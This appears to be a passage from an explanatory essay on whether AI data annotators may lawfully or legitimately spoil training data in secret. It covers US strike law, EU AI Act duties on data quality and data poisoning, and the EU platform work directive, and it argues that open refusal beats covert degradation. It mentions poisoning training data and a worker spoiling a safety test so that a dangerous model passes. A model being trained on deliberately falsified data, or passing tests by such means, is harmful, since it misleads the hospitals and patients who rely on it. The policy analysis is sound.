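Workers who cause damage may also have to pay for it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union under state law for losses from a strike, and eight of the nine justices agreed that the strike was not even arguably protected, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court rules against union over strike liability* (2023). It is unclear how far the ruling would extend to spoiled training data.

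An employer also has to be honest about its reasons. Dismissing an employee for organising a petition is unlawful, even if the employer gives suspicious data as the reason.

Independent contractors fall outside the Act, so a company can drop them even for refusing work together openly and peacefully. Their rights depend mostly on their contracts, which deliberately bad work would usually breach. Calling workers contractors doesn't make them contractors, though. The NLRB's *Board Modifies Independent Contractor Standard under National Labor Relations Act* reports that in 2023 the Board brought back a 2014 test of contractor status and found that an opera company's makeup artists and hairstylists were employees. Some annotators might successfully argue that they are employees too.

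### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the data more directly. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some that sort job applicants or form part of medical devices. A contract-drafting tool for a hospital would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, *Article 10* of the Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must manage annotation and labelling appropriately, identify shortcomings that prevent compliance, and work out how to fix them.

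The European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate the training data. The same paragraph first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which is a poor description of an annotator whom the developer hired and gave access to the data. A court might therefore decide that the paragraph doesn't cover her. Article 10 would still require the developer to deal with her errors, because it applies regardless of who made the errors or why.

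The Act also supports publishing score ranges. Article 13, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires a system's instructions to include its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. An unresolved doubt about a grader seems to be such a circumstance.

None of these duties applies yet. After a postponement in July 2026, they are due to apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

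The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers online platforms that use automated systems to monitor or manage people working in the EU, and much of it protects contractors as well as employees. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. If an automated system contributed to the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if she asks for a review. A data company that suspended people because of an agreement score would therefore have to tell them why. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

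The directive also bars a platform's automated systems from processing workers' private conversations or data on their emotional state, so a company couldn't scan contractors' chats for a motive such as resentment of AI. Other monitoring has already drawn complaints, which the privacy group noyb filed in October 2026 over how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports five complaints in four countries. Scale AI rejects them, saying it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

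### Whether covert resistance can be legitimate

Some people would defend covert degradation as a labour tactic for workers who have no better one. Many annotators do have few options. Outlier's contractors sign confidentiality agreements and mostly don't know who the client is, and AlgorithmWatch's report points out that people scattered around the world have nowhere to meet or organise. American law gives contractors little help, and critics object to its limits on partial strikes even for employees. OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law* argues that the NLRB has never adequately explained why workers without a union lose protection when they refuse only part of their work. Block, in *Making Bad Law Worse*, warns that limits on repeated short strikes could leave many low-wage workers with almost no right to strike.

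Disloyalty is also a poor test of whether a tactic is legitimate. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting in Jefferson Standard with two colleagues, observed that many accepted labour tactics would look disloyal between friends. Strikes are meant to hurt the employer and often hurt its customers too.

But customers know about a strike. American law lets hospital workers strike but requires their union to give at least ten days' written notice, so the hospital has time to arrange other care. A hospital that buys a drafting model gets no notice that some of the model's training data was false. It may sign a contract without the exemption for data leaks and find out only after a leak, when its staff, who had no part in the dispute, suffer the consequences. False training data in a medical system could do much more harm.

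Covert degradation is also a weak way to bargain. An employer can't offer concessions to end a protest it doesn't know about. If it does suspect sabotage, honest annotators face extra checks and the risk of being wrongly flagged. One anonymous contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst output to sabotage models, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

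A harder case is a worker who believes the system itself will hurt people and may think a worse model would be safer. The developer might release the worse model anyway, and spoiling a safety test could even help a dangerous one pass. Refusing the work and telling someone why would serve her purpose better.

Open refusal, like that of Meta's employees, can also do a developer a lot of harm, but it adds no false data. Withholding information is also easier to defend than giving deliberately poor feedback, at least when the worker never agreed to share what she withholds. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that in Kenya, where many annotators earn only a few dollars a day, the Data Labelers Association campaigns openly for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements.

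Openly refusing work takes courage when a company can drop a contractor without giving a reason. A developer that punishes open refusal has less right to complain about covert resistance, but the people who rely on its model have just as much right to sound data. The developer could let annotators decline any task or project without losing access to other work, and publish how many decline.
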